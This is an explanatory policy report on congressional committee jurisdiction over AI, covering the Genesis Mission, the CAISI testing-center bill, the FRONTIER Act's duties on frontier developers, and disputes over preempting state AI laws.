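The department's 17 national laboratories have very large computers, data from decades of experiments, and scientists who can check a model's predictions, all of which AI research in science needs. For example, when a laboratory wants a better battery material, simulating one candidate in detail may take a supercomputer hours, so researchers cannot simulate millions of them. Instead they can simulate a few thousand, train an AI model on the results, and use the model to estimate the rest quickly. They then check the most promising candidates with full simulations and physical experiments, because the model may be wrong about materials unlike those it was trained on.

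On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a national effort to use AI to speed up scientific discovery. The Department of Energy leads the mission with OSTP and brings together laboratories, universities and companies, according to *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Genesis Energy* (Babin, 2025).

The committee held a hearing on the Genesis Mission on December 10, with all 17 national laboratory directors in the audience. The witness, Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, compared the mission's scale to that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. He announced the first $320 million, for a shared computing platform called the American Science Cloud and for groups developing AI models for science. Most of the money was for national laboratories, including $30 million for Argonne, according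 to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025).

Both programs came from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the administration's 2025 budget law, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI, quantum computing, fusion energy remain Energy's top research priorities* (2025). The Science Committee did not lead work on that law, so it has done more to question officials about the mission than to design the program, although the laboratories depend on its earlier work. In its testimony, the Department of Energy (2025) credited the laboratories' capabilities to "decades of sustained bipartisan support from Congress."

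MeriTalk reported that Democrats used the hearing to ask whether the mission was feasible, whether it would protect private data and whether it would raise energy costs. Deborah Ross, the Energy Subcommittee's ranking member, accepted that the mission could double American research productivity within a decade but had reservations. Lofgren (2025), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Statement at Hearing on Genesis Mission*, objected to holding the hearing before Energy Secretary Chris Wright had appeared before the committee.

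By the committee's next major hearing on the subject, on July 22, 2026, the program had grown well beyond the department. OSTP director Michael Kratsios testified that agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it and that over 15 of them would take part, according to MeriTalk. An authorization from the committee could set goals for that spending and require regular reports on the results, but none of the ten June bills does so.

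### Groundwork or a substitute for rules?

Research and voluntary standards are a reasonable place to start. A law cannot sensibly require companies to pass a test that nobody has developed, and NIST can revise guidance much faster than Congress can amend a statute. Companies may also share more information with a center that cannot punish them. The Information Technology Industry Council endorsed the CAISI bill, which suggests that at least some companies would cooperate.

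The risk framework that NIST wrote under the 2020 Act is voluntary, but Texas gave it legal effect in its 2025 AI law. Under that law, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defense if it substantially complied with NIST's framework or a similar one.

The objection is that these bills let the companies whose products pose the risks decide whether to take part. A developer can decline to have its model tested if it expects a bad result, and can keep an embarrassing flaw out of the database. If CAISI found that hardly anyone followed its standards, it could only report that to Congress.

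The CAISI bill also limits how regulators could use the center's work. A state could require companies to run a test the center had developed. But if a company gave the center information showing that its model was dangerous, the state could not use that information to regulate the company and would need its own evidence.

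## Where does its authority end and that of Energy and Commerce or Armed Services begin?

The House Science Committee leads on civilian AI research, federal testing of AI models, and voluntary standards. The Energy and Commerce Committee normally leads on bills that impose requirements on AI companies, and the Armed Services Committee leads on military AI.

No committee has clear jurisdiction over the most disputed question, whether federal law should override ("preempt") state AI laws. Since 2025, Energy and Commerce has written one preemption provision, Science has been the primary committee for a bill containing another, and House leaders have tried to put a third into the annual defense bill.

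### What House Rule X gives each committee

Rule X doesn't mention AI in any of the three committees' lists. These are the entries that matter most for it:

| | Science | Energy and Commerce | Armed Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Scientific research in general | Biomedical research | Research "in support of the armed services" |
| Main subjects outside research | NIST, weights and measures | Interstate commerce, consumer protection, communications | The Department of Defense, the common defense |
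| Department of Energy | Energy research, nonmilitary laboratories | General management, national energy policy | Military applications of nuclear energy |

The broadest item in Energy and Commerce's jurisdiction is "Interstate and foreign commerce generally". AI companies sell their models across state lines, so almost any duty on them concerns interstate commerce. According to the House of Representatives' manual, the committee had jurisdiction in 1962 over a bill that let people sue over false advertising and other breaches of commercial ethics. A bill letting customers sue an AI developer for misleading claims would be closely similar.

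A bill about an agency does not always go to the committee that oversees the agency's department. Energy and Commerce has jurisdiction over the Department of Commerce, according to the *AI Primer for Congress* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. But the Science Committee has jurisdiction over NIST, which is part of that department. A bill assigning NIST a new AI test and a bill giving the commerce secretary power over AI companies can therefore have different primary committees.

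The Science Committee's authority over research also has a large exception for biomedical research, which the House gave to Energy and Commerce in 1975. A bill to fund AI for drug discovery would probably go to that committee.

The two committees can work on different parts of the same problem, as they have with data centers. Science's June bill deals with measuring the centers' energy and water use. On September 3, an Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on drinking water bills, partly because data centers are adding to the demands on water systems, according to the full committee.

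The Science Committee can still examine regulation that it has no authority to write. Babin and Obernolte asked the Government Accountability Office to review federal and state AI laws, according to the committee's *SST Leaders Request GAO Review of Federal and State AI Regulations*. The findings could inform a preemption bill even if another committee wrote it.

### Civilian and military research

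Whether Science or Armed Services has jurisdiction over research depends on whom the research is for, not on the technology. Science has jurisdiction over a program in which NSF pays a university laboratory to study why image-recognition models fail, but Armed Services has jurisdiction if the Army pays the same laboratory to make those models work on a drone.

A connection to national security isn't enough to take a civilian program away from the Science Committee. The CAISI bill covers testing whether AI can help with cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, but it went only to Science, probably because a civilian agency would do the testing.

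Jurisdiction over the Department of Energy is harder to divide because all three committees have a share. Until 1977, a joint committee of the House and Senate handled atomic energy. When Congress abolished that committee, the House gave military applications to Armed Services and nuclear research to Science. Energy and Commerce received the same authority over nuclear energy as it had over other energy, and in 1981 it also gained jurisdiction over the department's general management.

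The Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's program for using AI in science, could involve all three committees. A bill setting research goals for the mission at Argonne National Laboratory would go to Science. A bill creating a senior post to run AI across the whole department would look like general management, which falls under Energy and Commerce. If a bill also let weapons designers use the mission's computers, Armed Services would have a claim. These assignments are based on the text of Rule X, not on an actual referral.

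### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. It would regulate the developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the duties increase with the size of the company:

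- **Every frontier developer** would publish a report on each new model and notify the Commerce Department of a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- **Large developers** would also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they had. The category covers companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
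- **Very large developers**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also hire an organization licensed by the Commerce Department. It would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough, as well as whether the company followed its own plan.

The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

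States could not impose new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still enforce general consumer protection laws and write laws to protect children from AI.

The House referred the bill to Energy and Commerce first and additionally to Science, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page. Energy and Commerce's lead makes sense because most of the bill imposes duties on companies. The bill also repeatedly uses the phrase "interstate or foreign commerce", even in its definitions, which closely matches the committee's entry in Rule X. The phrase may not have been meant to influence the referral, because Congress's constitutional power to regulate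 companies also rests on interstate commerce.

The reason for the Science Committee's share of the referral is less obvious. The bill doesn't mention NIST, and the reports it requires on the audit market and on emergency orders go to other committees. Science was probably included because the bill relies on technical methods for measuring AI risks, which resemble NIST's work. The referral may also reflect the bill's definition of AI, which comes from the 2020 law that originated in the Science Committee. The House gave no reasons with the referral, so both explanations are inferences from the bill's text.

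LegiScan showed no further action on the bill as of September 2026.

### The Uniformity Act

Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act (H.R. 5388) in September 2025. It would stop states for five years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. The House made Science the primary committee and referred the bill to Energy and Commerce, Armed Services and nine other committees, according to congress.wiki, an unofficial site that tracks legislation.

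This seems odd at first, since the moratorium affects companies and states much more than laboratories. The sponsor's press release, *Baumgartner Introduces Bill to Codify Trump Executive Order* (Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner, 2025), also put preemption first, describing the bill as creating a national framework "by preempting conflicting state-level regulations".

The rest of the text suggests an explanation. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), the president's science adviser or the director of OSTP would work with other White House officials on a national AI plan, due within 30 days. The plan would set goals for AI research and testing and align federal risk management with NIST's guidance. OSTP and NIST are within the Science Committee's jurisdiction. The bill gives no agency new power to regulate AI companies,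 so Energy and Commerce had a weaker claim to it than to the FRONTIER Act.

The plan probably also explains the number of committees, because it had to cover government procurement, infrastructure security and small businesses, among other subjects. Preemption alone is a poor explanation, because the FRONTIER Act also overrides state laws but went to only two committees. Oversight and Government Reform was not one of them, even though its jurisdiction includes relations between the federal government and the states.

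The House referred a third bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, much like Baumgartner's. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Obernolte introduced it in April 2026. The House sent it first to Science and additionally to Energy and Commerce and five other committees, according to GovInfo's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). Three referrals are too few to establish a rule, but they show that Science can lead on a wide-ranging AI bill.

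A committee can lead on a bill without acting on it. Plural Policy's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) lists the latest action on Baumgartner's bill as a December 2025 referral to a "Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations." The Science Committee's subcommittee is called Investigations and Oversight, so the entry probably concerns one of the other eleven committees.

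### Combining both committees' subjects

On June 4, 2026, seven weeks before the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They had not introduced it, so the House did not refer it to a committee. According to a summary from Trahan's office, one part would let CAISI hire technical experts at higher pay, and the next would make large AI developers publish their safety plans. Rule X gives the first subject to Science and the second to Energy and Commerce.

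The draft would also override for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake", arguing that state lawmakers had protected the public from technology companies while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it did too little to justify overriding the states.

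The draft's subjects then moved forward in separate bills. Three weeks later the Science Committee approved its own CAISI bill. In July the duties on developers reappeared in the FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors had developed as part of the same framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

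Splitting the subjects let the CAISI bill advance without an agreement on preemption, but it also means Congress could pass one half without the other. If only the FRONTIER Act became law, the Commerce Department would have to oversee the largest developers while its existing testing center still lacked a secure legal basis.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the draft's because it covers only three areas, but it has no expiration date.

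### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In the first major attempt at preemption in this Congress, Energy and Commerce wrote a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into its part of the 2025 budget bill, so the measure did not depend on an ordinary referral. For such bills, Congress first passes a budget resolution in which it instructs particular committees to write sections within their jurisdiction. The Senate can then pass the bill with a simple majority, which makes it attractive for disputed measures.

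The same section provided $500 million for the Commerce Department to use AI across the government. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade group for network and internet companies, wrote to Energy and Commerce chairman Brett Guthrie in support of both the money and the moratorium.

The House passed the budget bill with the moratorium in May 2025. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove its own version of the moratorium, and the bill became law without one. Baumgartner introduced his five-year moratorium that September.

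### What a committee keeps when it waives a bill

A committee with a claim to part of a bill can let the bill go ahead without considering it. When it does, the chairs of the two committees normally exchange letters, which then go into the *Congressional Record*.

In March 2022, for example, the Judiciary Committee agreed not to consider the Medical Marijuana Research Act, which Energy and Commerce was responsible for. In the floor statement *Medical Marijuana Research Act*, Pallone (2022), then chairman of Energy and Commerce, acknowledged that Judiciary kept its full jurisdiction over that bill and similar future bills.

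The letters matter because past referrals can strengthen a committee's claim to later bills. Without the letters, Energy and Commerce could cite the 2022 bill as evidence that Judiciary had given up the subject. Waiver letters often also ask the other chair to support including the waiving committee in negotiations with the Senate.

The Science Committee could do the same with the FRONTIER Act if House leaders wanted a quick vote. It would give up its chance to amend the sections on testing methods during committee consideration, but it would keep its claim to jurisdiction over the next bill on that subject.

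### Civilian AI policy in the defense bill

Armed Services affects civilian AI policy mainly through the annual defense bill, the NDAA. The Science Committee's 2020 AI Act became law as part of an NDAA, and other civilian measures pass the same way. The fiscal 2026 NDAA, for example, included survivor benefits for the families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025).

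When a defense bill contains provisions on NIST or civilian research, the Science Committee can claim jurisdiction over them by letter. If the House and Senate hold a formal conference to resolve their differences, the Speaker can appoint Science Committee members as negotiators ("conferees") for those provisions only. In recent years, however, party leaders and the senior members of the two Armed Services committees have often settled the text informally, in which case the Science Committee has influence only if they consult it.

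Attaching its provisions to a larger bill gives the committee a much better chance of enacting them and avoids the wait for separate floor time. But the committee gives up control over the final text, and negotiators can drop its provisions to settle an unrelated dispute. It normally keeps jurisdiction over the subject, as Science did with the 2020 Act.

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, with President Trump's support. Preemption could have become law this way without a markup in either Science or Energy and Commerce. Members of both parties objected, and the final bill left it out. Trump then signed an executive order on December 11 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order did not itself override those laws.

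The House Armed Services Committee approved the fiscal 2027 NDAA on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, as Cooper and Burke noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

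One dispute over the 2027 bill concerns AI chip exports. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued that Congress should leave out export provisions that could harm the American chip industry. He wrote on November 17, while Congress was still working on the bill. Export controls belong to Foreign Affairs in the House and, according to the Future of Life Institute, to the Banking Committee in the Senate, not to Armed Services in either chamber.

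### One committee or several?

The main argument for dividing AI among committees is expertise. Baumgartner's bill would make it federal policy to rely on "primary regulators' expertise" in each sector instead of regulating AI as one subject. The bill is about agencies, but the same reasoning applies to Congress, where Armed Services knows more about weapons than Science does, and Energy and Commerce knows more about medical products.

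Divided jurisdiction also provides a check. On the FRONTIER Act, Energy and Commerce can consider whether the penalties are fair, while Science considers whether the required assessments would measure anything useful. A company that persuaded one committee to weaken the bill would still face review by the other.

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission criticized Congress for dividing jurisdiction over homeland security among dozens of committees and subcommittees, and recommended a single main committee in each chamber. The House created a permanent Homeland Security Committee in January 2005, but other committees kept large parts of the subject. Existing committees would probably resist an AI committee in the same way, since it would have to take AI research from Science, consumer protection from Energy and Commerce, and military AI from Armed Services.

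It's less clear how much of the delay on AI comes from shared jurisdiction. Baumgartner's bill went to twelve committees and has made little progress. But the CAISI bill, which only Science had to consider, had not reached the House floor by mid-November 2026 either.

A more modest option is to follow the Senate, where the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation handles both NIST and consumer protection and so can legislate on tests and companies' duties together. Doing the same in the House would remove the split that separated the CAISI bill from the FRONTIER Act, but one chair could then block both.
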